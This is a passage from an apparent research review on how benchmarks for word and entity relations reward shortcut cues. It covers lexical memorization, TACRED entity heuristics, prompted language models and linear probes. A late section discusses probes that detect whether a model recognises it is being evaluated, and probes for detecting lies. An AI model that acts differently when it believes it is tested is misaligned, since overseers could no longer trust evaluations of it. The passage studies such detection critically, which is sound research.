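The first term measures how much x looks like a typical member of a category, and the second measures how much y looks like a typical category. No term depends on both words. Levy, Remus and colleagues made this argument in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015), and Roller and Erk wrote out the algebra in *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016).

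It follows that for any classifier of this type:

score(cat, animal) + score(apple, fruit) = score(cat, fruit) + score(apple, animal)

The same limit prevents a classifier that scores each word separately from using a match cue. If it accepts that a cat is an animal and that an apple is a fruit, it must also accept at least one of the false pairs, that a cat is a fruit or that an apple is an animal. More generally, shuffling the second words among any set of pairs doesn't change the average score.

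Some systems used the difference between the vectors, y − x, but a linear classifier still scores each word separately, because w · (y − x) = w · y − w · x. Current language models don't have this limitation, because they process both words together and combine them in non-linear ways. They can still learn to judge each word separately if that is enough to do well on the dataset.

### Lexical memorization and lexical splits

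Suppose the training set contains (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all positive. A classifier may learn to accept any pair with "animal" in second position, including (sofa, animal). Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorization. According to Roller and Erk, Levy's group tested classifiers that used either the two words' vectors joined together or the difference between them. They used five datasets, two with only the kind-of relation and three with a wider range of word relations. Levy and colleagues concluded that both methods had learned how typical the second word was as a category, not how the two words were related.

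Levy and colleagues proposed testing with a lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words. If "animal" is in the training set, it doesn't occur in the test set, so what a model has memorised about it doesn't help. The classifiers did much worse on this split.

*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) repeated the comparison on a larger dataset of 70,679 pairs from WordNet (a database of word relations) and similar resources. A fifth of the pairs were positive. The negatives had some other relation, such as part and whole, so a model could not reject them merely for being unrelated.

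They also tested a model, HypeNET, that uses the wording that connects x and y when both occur in the same sentence. In "animals such as cats", for example, the words "such as" suggest that cats are a kind of animal. HypeNET turns each connecting phrase into a vector with a small neural network and averages these vectors, giving more weight to frequent phrases. One version uses only the phrases, and another adds the vectors of the two words. The table gives F1 scores.

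| Method | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Joined word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, connecting phrases only | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| HypeNET, phrases and word vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| SLQS (compares how general the words' contexts are) | 0.589 | 0.464 |

SLQS falls by 0.125 on the lexical split, more than the 0.109 drop for the classifier that uses joined vectors, even though SLQS is a fixed formula with only a few settings to adjust and can't have memorised any words. The test pairs in the lexical split must therefore be harder for some other reason. The split also discards 60% of all pairs, because many combine a training word with a test word, and this leaves the trained models with less than half as many examples. A lower score on a lexical split thus has at least three possible causes: lexical memorization, harder test pairs and less training data.

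HypeNET also does worse on the lexical split, even when it uses only the phrases. Its developers found that on the random split it learned specific patterns, such as "X is a Y published" for magazines. On the lexical split it learned only the general pattern "X is a Y", which also fits "chocolate is a big problem". On the random split, 29% of the pairs the full model wrongly accepted were true pairs in reverse order, although many of these were near-synonyms like "story" and "fiction".

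Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan also question whether the lexical split is the right test. In practice, a system has usually already seen at least one of the words in a new pair. If "animal" was a category in hundreds of earlier pairs, it is more likely to be one in the next pair, and a system that ignores this wastes useful evidence. This is a good reason to let a model use a word's prior (how often it fills a given role), but a score from the random split still doesn't reliably measure whether the model can tell that a cat is an animal and a sofa is not.

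### New words in a familiar role

A lexical split prevents a model from using memorised words, but not from recognising new words that resemble them. *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) gives the example of "device" in the training set and "appliance" in the test set. Both words are typical categories and have similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned to predict "yes" for "device" will also tend to predict "yes" for "appliance".

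This may be why Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg's classifiers lost little on a lexical split. They also suspect that Levy and colleagues found such large drops partly because of small training sets. Levy and colleagues discarded about half the pairs and divided the rest equally, which left roughly a quarter for training. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg discarded about 30% and trained on nine tenths of the remainder.

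To find out what such a classifier recognises in a new word, Roller and Erk trained a linear classifier on joined vectors and looked for the words closest to its learned weights for y. Hardly any of these were training words, which suggests that the classifier had not memorised the training words. They then looked for the closest contexts. On BLESS, a dataset built around 200 concrete nouns, the top six were all "such as" contexts, as in "such as submarines".

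The vectors preserved traces of how authors use category words, since people write "vehicles such as submarines" but rarely "submarines such as vehicles". The classifier learned to detect these traces from labelled word pairs alone. This method is more general than memorising a list, which explains how the classifier can do well on unfamiliar words. But it still depends on only one word of the pair, so a word that often precedes "such as" gets a high score whatever the other word is.

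The "such as" contexts were less prominent on another dataset, LEDS, whose makers created the negatives by shuffling the words of the positives. Roller and Erk attribute this to the shuffling, which puts the same words under both labels and so makes it harder for the classifier to find a signal in either word alone.

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg used mismatched pairs to test for this weakness. They started with a part of BLESS in which the classifier had to separate true kind-of pairs from random pairs of nouns. For each true pair, they kept the first word and took the second from another true pair, which gave 139 new negatives such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The best classifier on joined vectors accepted 121 of them (87%) as true. Its average precision among the 100 highest-scoring pairs, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.995 to 0.575.

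This is strong evidence because every mismatched pair has words in their usual roles and lacks only the relation. The classifier was linear, so the algebra above predicts this type of failure. The wrongly accepted pairs mostly had second words like "animal", "object" and "vehicle", which occur in many true pairs. A hand-written formula that compares the contexts of the two words scored only 0.818 on the original pairs, but did not get worse when the mismatched pairs were added (0.882).

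### Models that compare the two words

In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) trained non-linear classifiers on difference vectors for nine relations, including part-whole, and tested them on related pairs mixed with an equal number of random ones. The part-whole classifier found 96% of the true pairs, but only 13% of the pairs it accepted were correct. For example, it wrongly accepted (series, radio).

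They then retrained the classifiers with two additional kinds of negative: true pairs in reverse order, and true pairs with the second word replaced by another from the same relation. For the part-whole relation, precision rose from 13% to 95%, while recall fell from 96% to 84%. For the kind-of relation, precision was already 95% and rose to 99%, while recall fell from 92% to 84%. On a lexical split, the additional negatives also kept precision high but greatly reduced recall. A linear classifier could not have learned to reject the pairs with replaced words in general, because it gives them the same average score as the true pairs.

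The other response was to give the classifier a comparison of the two words. Roller and Erk added the similarity of the words' vectors to their "such as" detectors and passed all of these features to a non-linear classifier. On test words that did not occur in training, this raised the F1 score from 0.794 to 0.901 on LEDS, but only from 0.612 to 0.631 on BLESS.

Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, used a simpler method. They multiplied each number in x's vector by the corresponding number in y's, then appended the products to the joined vectors. This lets even a linear classifier use terms that depend on both words. They also ran a partial-input baseline that used only the second word. The classifiers chose among several relations, and the table gives the F1 scores of the best linear ones.

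| Dataset and split | Second word only | Both words, scored separately | With products added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS, random | 84.4 | 83.8 | 89.5 |
| BLESS, lexical | 69.9 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| BLESS, unseen topic | 70.9 | 69.9 | 77.0 |
| ROOT09, random | 68.5 | 65.9 | 84.6 |
| ROOT09, lexical | 66.7 | 66.0 | 77.9 |

On BLESS, a linear classifier gains nothing from the first word unless it can compare the two words. The second word's part of speech often indicates the relation, since a verb suggests an event and an adjective suggests an attribute. Adding products of the two words' features helps most on ROOT09, whose creators deliberately included mismatched pairs. Non-linear classifiers can learn some comparison without these products, and they reached 87.3 that way on ROOT09's random split.

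However, the comparison may do little more than check whether the two words share a topic. Vu and Shwartz found that the average similarity of the two words in BLESS was 0.14 for random pairs and between 0.28 and 0.43 for the true relations. Without the products, one of their classifiers labelled (cloak, hurl) as an event because "hurl" is a verb. With the products, it correctly labelled the pair as random because the words have little in common. A classifier that combines "this word is usually a category" with "these words are about the same subject" would correctly accept (salmon, animal) and reject (salmon, weapon) without having learned that a salmon is an animal.

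Mismatched pairs expose a model that judges each word separately, but a model can still pass the test by recognising whether the two words share a topic. Testing on an unseen topic does not prevent this, because the two words of a test pair can still share a topic, as with the cross-topic splits in authorship verification. A model cannot use similarity to tell which relation holds between closely connected words, such as (sparrow, wing) and (bird, sparrow).

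### Names, types and events

When the items are names in a sentence, a model can use the names, their types and the rest of the sentence. All three are legitimate evidence, but each can become a shortcut. For example, a model that has often seen Microsoft and OpenAI together in reports of an investment may answer "investor" for any sentence that mentions both, including one about a conference they attended.

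The types of the two entities can reveal the relation just as well. In TACRED, only one relation connects a person with a religion. In *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tested a TACRED-trained model on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that contain a person and a religion. The model predicted that the person belonged to the religion in 8,156 cases (38%). In a random sample of 100 of these predictions, 42 were wrong.

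When the entity types fit several relations, such as date of birth and date of death for a person and a date, the model also has to use the event mentioned in the sentence. Rosenman and colleagues describe a rule that answers "date of birth" if the sentence mentions a birth and the two entities are a person and a date. This works for "Steve Jobs was born in California in 1955". But if Ed was born in 1561, the son of John and Mary, the rule also gives 1561 as the birth date of both his parents.

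TACRED rarely exposes this mistake. Only 3.46% of its sentences contain pairs with different labels, so there are few examples in which a relation holds for one pair in a sentence but not for another. The people who built the dataset also favoured pairs that were likely to be related, to avoid paying for thousands of "no relation" labels. If a sentence mentioned a birth, they would usually pick the person who was born. Most pairs labelled "no relation" therefore come from sentences with no relevant event, and a model can recognise them without working out who did what.

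To test whether models used the combined rule, Rosenman and colleagues built a challenge set from real sentences:

1. They trained a model based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, on TACRED and ran it on a large number of Wikipedia sentences.
2. They kept sentences in which the model had assigned the same relation to at least two pairs of suitable types, because at least one of those answers was probably wrong.
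3. They drew 100 such sentences for each of 30 relations.
4. Two of them decided for every candidate pair whether the relation held.

The result was 3,000 sentences with 10,844 labelled pairs. In 57% of the sentences, the relation held for one pair but not another. A model that used only the combined rule would accept nearly all pairs, so it would be wrong about almost every pair without the relation.

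| Model | F1 on TACRED | Correct on pairs with the relation | Correct on pairs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| BERT | 67.5 | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| KnowBERT | 71.5 | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 82.9% | 65.3% |
| SpanBERT, trained to answer questions | 59.1 | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| BERT, trained to answer questions | 52.0 | 62.9% | 70.9% |
| ALBERT, trained to answer questions | 61.4 | 71.5% | 78.8% |

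The first four models were trained on TACRED, and all did better on pairs with the relation. SpanBERT's 42.5% makes the problem look worse than it is, because Rosenman and colleagues selected sentences that it was likely to get wrong. The other three models correctly classified 63% to 65% of the pairs without the relation. They evidently connected the event with the right people some of the time, but they got more than a third of these pairs wrong.

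The last three models had never trained on TACRED. They had learned to find answers to questions in a text, so Rosenman and colleagues turned each pair into questions such as "Who founded FB?" and accepted the relation if the model's answer matched. These models scored much lower on TACRED but rejected more of the false pairs, partly because they accepted fewer pairs overall, whether true or false. For BERT, the loss on true pairs almost cancels the gain on false ones, leaving overall accuracy nearly unchanged (67.1% and 67.4%). SpanBERT's overall accuracy rose from 63.5% to 75.5%, but this comparison is unfair to the version trained on TACRED, because that version was used to choose the sentences.

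Rosenman and colleagues also added half of the challenge set to the training data and tested on the other half. SpanBERT's accuracy on pairs without the relation rose from 41.6% to 83.4%, while its accuracy on pairs with the relation fell only from 89.5% to 85.7%. Its F1 score on TACRED rose only from 70.8 to 71.0. The model could therefore do much better, but the TACRED test could not detect the difference. Some of the improvement may be specific to the challenge set, because both halves were selected the same way.

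### Replacing the names

The challenge set does not test what models know about particular names. Researchers have measured this by hiding everything in a sentence except the names, or by replacing the names and keeping the rest. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) did both in *EntRED* with LUKE, a language model with special representations for entities. Following a method from 2022, they masked every word except the names in TACRED's test sentences, and LUKE still predicted the right label in more than 70% of cases.

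This figure doesn't separate the effect of names from the effect of types, since a reader can usually tell from a name whether it belongs to a person or a company. The figure would also be less striking if many of these cases were labeled "no relation", because a model that is given no sentence may default to that answer.

They then replaced names in the sentences where the model had guessed the right relation from the names alone. A program drew each new person or organisation, matching the type of the original, from a list of over 900,000 Wikipedia names. If the model could still guess the right relation from the new names, the program drew again. Replacing the names doesn't change the relation in the sentence, because "lives in Miami" expresses the same relation whoever the person is.

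| Version of LUKE | F1 on TACRED | F1 with replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| Names hidden, types given | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Names and types given | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| With CoRE (2022), which corrects for the name-only answer | 74.6 | 61.7 |

The standard model lost 38% of its score when names were replaced, but the score with replaced names was 16 points higher when the input stated their types. Much of the standard model's loss may therefore have come from unfamiliar names whose type it could not recognise, and only the rest from associations between particular names and relations. The selection of names also matters, because the program kept only names that did not suggest the right answer, and some of these probably suggested a wrong one.

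Later results are milder. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, also replaced names with others of the same type from Wikipedia, so that the test names did not overlap with the training names. They tested LUKE on TACRED and two specialised datasets, along with a version that mixes each name's vector with random noise and penalises the model for retaining details of the name.

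| Dataset | Standard, original names | Standard, replaced names | With noise, original names | With noise, replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (general) | 71.1 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| REFinD (finance) | 75.0 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| BioRED (biomedicine) | 56.9 | 51.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

On TACRED the standard model lost 7 points when names were replaced, compared with 28 in *EntRED*. Both results come from the same model and original dataset, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how the names are replaced, perhaps on how strongly the new names point to a wrong answer. Hiding the names completely gave worse results than keeping them. The model with hidden names scored 63.6 on the original TACRED test and 61.7 with replaced names. Names evidently carry information that a model needs, just as a word's prior does, so removing them does not isolate the relation.

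A name can also indicate a sentence's topic or source. Only 420 different names fill the first position in TACRED's 15,509 test examples, and one company, ShopperTrak, fills it 270 times. Sentences that share such a frequent name are about one subject and may come from a handful of articles. If most of them have the same label, a model that relies on the name is using a topic cue, and perhaps a corpus cue as well. A match cue is much less likely here than in the benchmarks of paired texts, because both names come from the same sentence and so share its source and usually its topic, whatever the label.

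The small loss on REFinD doesn't show that the model has learned financial relations. Mensah and colleagues replaced each name with another of the same type, which leaves the type cue intact. REFinD includes the types in its relation names, as in "organisation, date: formed on". A model that answers "formed on" whenever it sees a company and a date would give the same answer after any such replacement. To detect that rule, the test needs sentences that pair a company with the date of an event other than its formation, like the false birth dates in the challenge set.

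## Do large language models that were not trained on the benchmark still use these cues?

Most of the models discussed so far were trained on a benchmark's own training pairs. Researchers now often prompt a large language model instead, describing the relation in words and asking for the label of a given pair. The model then has no labelled pairs from which to learn, for example, that the negatives come from newspapers.

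In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared trained and prompted models on classifying single texts as misinformation or accurate reports. They used a language model to rewrite the texts so that a cue, such as positive or negative sentiment, went with one label in training and the other in the test. The table shows average accuracy on 16 datasets.

| Model | Original texts | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
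|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

The trained models nearly always gave the answer the cue suggested, which was now wrong. The prompted models hardly changed, but they weren't very good at the task to begin with.

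A prompted model can still acquire a cue from pretraining or from the prompt. Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, gives it associations with names and topics, and that text may include the benchmark itself. The prompt may contain examples that share a cue.

### Beliefs about names and topics

In natural language inference, a model might predict that a hypothesis follows from a premise merely because it judges the hypothesis to be true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tests for this by prompting models to judge whether each hypothesis is true, then replacing the premises so that the hypotheses no longer follow. For example, "Google owns YouTube" follows from "Google bought YouTube" but not from "Google criticised YouTube".

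The right answer was now always "no", but the models were more likely to output "yes" for hypotheses they treated as true. A general bias toward "yes" can't explain this, because it would affect all hypotheses equally. Whether a model treats a hypothesis as true works as a single-item cue, but this cue comes from pretraining instead of the benchmark's labels.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this habit does harm only when the model doesn't treat the premise as true. A true premise can't entail a false hypothesis, so a true hypothesis is more likely to follow from it, though it doesn't always. A benchmark made of true statements about well-known people and companies would therefore tend to reward a model for checking whether the hypothesis is true. Both papers tested models that are now old, so they don't show how strong the habit is in current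 ones.

Beliefs about a topic could have a similar effect. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) prompted models to label sentences as arguing for a position, arguing against it or making no argument (neutral). One of their two collections, the UKP corpus, has about 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics. They examined the errors of three of the strongest models, including GPT-5.2. On the death penalty, 43% of the errors were neutral sentences that the models labelled as opposing. On marijuana legalisation, the most common error was labelling neutral sentences as supporting (33%).

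Pietroń and colleagues also compared the errors of one of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, on the two sides of the death penalty debate. Sentences in favour of the death penalty accounted for 37.7% of its errors and sentences against it for 21.2%, although the corpus has more than twice as many sentences against. So the model was about four times as likely to misclassify a sentence in favour as one against.

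Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with the position people usually take on it. This association can help a model on this benchmark, because 71% of the arguments about the death penalty are against it. The imbalance doesn't explain the pattern on marijuana, where the corpus has slightly more arguments against legalisation than for it. But some of the "neutral" sentences may actually be for or against the topic, so the errors are only suggestive evidence of the association. A stricter test would change the topic of a sentence and keep the rest of its wording.

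### Benchmarks in the pretraining data

Most of the tasks in *ArgBench* predate large language models, so their texts and labels have had years to spread across the web, and a model may have memorised some of the labels. A model that saw thousands of labelled pairs in pretraining has in effect trained on the benchmark and may have learned the cues too.

The risk depends on where the labels come from. Pietroń and colleagues' other collection, Args.me, takes arguments from debating websites, which usually list them under "for" or "against". A model's training data may therefore include the answer from the original page even if it doesn't include the dataset. In the UKP corpus, paid workers added the labels later, so training data could include them only if it included a copy of the corpus.

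In a check made for another purpose, Pietroń and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's answers with the original labels of 2,000 UKP sentences about abortion. The model disagreed with 442 of the labels, so it can't have memorised them all, though it may have memorised some of those it matched. An annotator on the team relabelled the 442 sentences, agreeing with GPT-5.2 on 87 and disagreeing on the other 355.

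GPT-5.2's higher score on Args.me could be partly due to memorization, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily find out how much. Membership inference can't determine this, because the attacks described earlier ranged from useless to modestly successful once members and non-members were matched.

### Cues in the prompt's examples

Researchers often put a few labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), but these can mislead the model. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*. Their examples suggest that "POS tagging" and "named entity recognition", two language processing tasks, go with the relation "compare". The language model then also answers "compare" for a sentence about applying a model to one task instead of the other, where the correct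 label is "no relation". This single illustration doesn't show how often such errors happen.

With so few examples, a cue can easily arise by chance. Suppose a prompt contains two related and two unrelated pairs. An irrelevant feature that half of all texts have, such as a comma in the first sentence, lines up perfectly with the labels with probability:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

Many such features exist, so some will nearly always fit the examples in a prompt. Cues in the benchmark are more worrying because they also raise the score on the test pairs. In the earlier benchmark with 20 topics and random negatives, both unrelated examples would pair items from different topics in about 90% of prompts (0.95²), so the rule "same topic means related" would fit all four examples.

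*ArgBench* compares prompts with no examples to prompts with four examples drawn at random from the training set. With the four examples, average F1 on argument mining tasks (which include finding arguments as well as relating them) rose from 0.306 to 0.308 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and fell from 0.352 to 0.333 for the 32-billion version. Learning a cue shared by the examples and the test set should raise the score, so these two models apparently learned little from the examples about either cues or the task. However, the averages could hide gains on individual tasks. A more informative experiment would be to show a model examples that fit a cue and then test it on pairs that contradict the cue.

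### What recent scores on relation tasks can show

Pietroń and colleagues report results on arguments for models up to GPT-5.2. The first row of the table shows the score from always choosing the most common label for each topic or website.

| Model | UKP (for, against, no argument) | Args.me (for, against) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 56% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 80.8% |
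| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 91.9% |

In the UKP corpus, most sentences without an argument are about the same topic as the arguments. These matched negatives prevent a model from reaching 78% merely by checking the topic. It could still use single-item cues, since words such as "should" suggest an argument whatever the position. Args.me has no unrelated pairs, so GPT-5.2's 91.9% there is evidence that it can usually tell support from opposition, but not that it would reject an irrelevant argument.

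The relation tasks in *ArgBench* have similar limits. Three of them have only the labels "support" and "attack", so a model can't get the answer from a shared topic, but it also never has to reject an unrelated pair. A fourth task is to decide whether two sentences are related. The prompts for all four also include the surrounding text, where a word like "because" may reveal the relation. The benchmark's averages for argument mining, which cover only one closed model, GPT-4.1, combine these tasks with quite different ones, so they are weak evidence of how well models classify relations.

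In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) prompted newer models on seven general benchmarks for relations between named entities, including TACRED. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.66. A model with half a billion parameters reached 0.83 after training on the benchmarks' training sets.

Christou and Tsoumakas compute F1 only over the actual relations, but a model still loses precision when it asserts a relation where none holds. This matters a lot on TACRED, where 78.6% of the pairs have no relation. If a model sees 1,000 TACRED pairs with this proportion, labels all 214 related pairs correctly, but also asserts a relation for half of the other 786, its precision is 214 / (214 + 393) = 0.35 and its F1 is only 0.52.

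In training, the small model learned the exact label names, which matter because a reasonable answer in other words counts as wrong. It also learned where each dataset draws the line between similar relations, and perhaps the dataset's cues. Because the scores can't separate these advantages, the small model's lead doesn't show that it is better at recognising relations.

TACRED's negatives are matched, since both names come from the same sentence. But few of them test whether a model connects an event with the right person, as the previous section describes, so even a perfect score would not show that a prompted model can do this.

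Yang and colleagues examined pairs without a relation by prompting Qwen2.5-14B on SciERC, a collection of scientific texts, again with both items in the same sentence. The model answered "no relation" for 45 of 1,475 unrelated pairs and asserted a relation for the other 1,430 (96.9%). A benchmark with only related pairs would not have revealed this weakness.

The model may be avoiding the answer "no relation", which it gave for only 45 of 2,455 pairs, so this result doesn't establish that it treats any two terms from the same sentence as related. It also overused particular labels, answering "evaluate for" 932 times although only 92 pairs had that relation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a comparable problem with yes-or-no questions about logic, where most models had a fixed leaning towards "yes" or "no" that their accuracy scores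 didn't show.

One could also distinguish these explanations by giving the model pairs of terms from unrelated documents. If it rejected those pairs, a shared topic would be the more likely cause. If it still asserted relations, the cause would be a tendency to assert a relation regardless of the pair.

Newer models may be less prone to this mistake. GPT-5.2 also often mistook neutral sentences for arguments, but not on the scale of Qwen2.5, since it reached 78% accuracy on UKP, where more than half the sentences are neutral. Yang and colleagues used a method that includes further training to reduce how often a model asserted relations for unrelated pairs, to an average of 7.9% across eight benchmarks. The training used examples from the benchmarks, so it may also have taught the model the benchmarks' cues.

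None of these evaluations tests the same prompted model on both random and matched negatives for one relation, which would directly measure how much the model relies on topic. The most recent models they cover are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken them, and how much the newest ones use these cues is unknown.

### Probes that read the source

Researchers also use a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), rather than its answers, to study what it has learned. They train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict a label from the activations. If the probe succeeds, they often conclude that the model represents the concept behind the label.

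But the probe was trained on labelled examples, even if the language model wasn't, so it can learn any cue that predicts the labels. Activations contain plenty of information about a text's source. Suh and Chang, for instance, used a probe to tell apart datasets of conversations.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning differently. Following common practice, they took 250 tasks for each kind from a different benchmark:

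- deduction from LogiQA 2.0, which has logic questions with four options
- induction from ARC-Challenge, which has science questions with four options
- abduction (finding the best explanation) from αNLI, which has two options

At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" labelled the same examples. The probe was still almost perfect on the two benchmarks with four options, so it didn't depend only on the number of options.

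Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. A probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the original probe had detected only the format.

This control can't support that conclusion. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts removes the average difference between the benchmarks, whatever its cause. Suppose the activations contained a perfect signal for deduction, equal to 1 for every LogiQA task and 0 for all others. The average for LogiQA would be 1, so subtracting each benchmark's average would leave 0 everywhere. The probe would fall to chance even though the model represented deduction perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove a genuine signal and suggest subtracting only the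 effects of length and the number of options.

The experiment does show that the 100% score was not evidence that the model represents reasoning, because recognising the benchmark would produce the same score. The same is true of any probe for a relation when the related and unrelated pairs come from different corpora.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the direction that separates two kinds of reasoning influences the model's answers. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two kinds and added it to the model's activations (called steering) while the model worked on tasks it had previously got wrong. The model got 40.0% of these tasks right, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

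The result gives no good reason to think that the direction affects reasoning, but it is only weak evidence against an effect, because the test used at most 15 tasks and could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Separating format from context

A better design varies the format and the concept independently. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which studies a model's ability to tell whether somebody is testing it or using it for real. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had reported a probe that made this distinction with an AUROC of 0.816. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored below 0.6, and the paper presented this as evidence that the probe had learned something meaningful. However, a model can also recognise a multiple-choice template by features other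 than length and punctuation.

Devbunova had a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions and took conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. She then trained two probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a standard probe using only ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, and a paired probe using all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as "evaluation".

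| Prompts | Right answer | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a benchmark | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting a user request as a benchmark question almost always changed the standard probe's answer, so the probe was evidently responding to the format. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had practically no effect, so the template caused the changes rather than the style. These results don't directly refute those of the 2025 probe, which was trained on different data.

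Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the context. But all the prompts labelled "real use", and none of the others, came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. Pairing removed the format cue but not this corpus cue, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT requests in either format.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matches its examples more closely. Its probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts that present the same task, once as a request for help and once as part of a test. The two versions match in style, length and topic, so neither source nor topic can distinguish them. But the test versions may mention a benchmark explicitly, so the probe could still respond to particular words.

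Matching the source doesn't remove a cue in the instructions either. Researchers may train a probe to detect lies by comparing a model's activations under instructions to lie and to tell the truth. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserts responses that don't state an answer, so neither instruction leads to a lie. The probes could still distinguish the two instructions, which means a high score on the original task doesn't show that they detect lying.

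## How can one test whether a score rests on a shortcut?

Some tests for telling a cue from the relation reuse the existing pairs and take a few minutes of computing, while others need people to write and check new pairs. The quick tests mainly show whether a cue is in the data. Finding out whether a model uses the cue usually takes more work.

### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline needs no new labels. The researcher deletes one part of every pair, such as the premise, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label.

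Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI without the premises. It used little more than single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, although the most common label covers 34.3% of them. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it labelled 53.9% and 52.3% of pairs correctly, where the most common label covers about 35%.

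Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows five of the ten datasets. SPR and DPR are older collections that other researchers had converted into inference pairs. Each SPR hypothesis states a property of someone or something in the premise, and each DPR hypothesis replaces a pronoun with a noun it might refer to.

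| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published result with both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SICK, inference | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

On SPR, the network without the premises did better than any published model with them. The gain over always guessing the most common label was largest on SNLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fit a given label. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of the cues to the writers' habits. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which both appear in the example in the writers' instructions. Neutral hypotheses add a reason or a purpose, which makes them longer. Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "sleeping", since sleeping rules out almost anything else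 a person in a photograph might be doing. None of these words is very frequent, so the 67% comes from many small habits.

Fact checking has the same problem. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that classifiers given only the claims in FEVER were competitive with the best models that also used the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a wider gap for the language model RoBERTa, which scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence, where guessing would score about 33%. When claims without enough information to judge were excluded, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. The evidence clearly helps, but a model can achieve most of its score from the claim alone.

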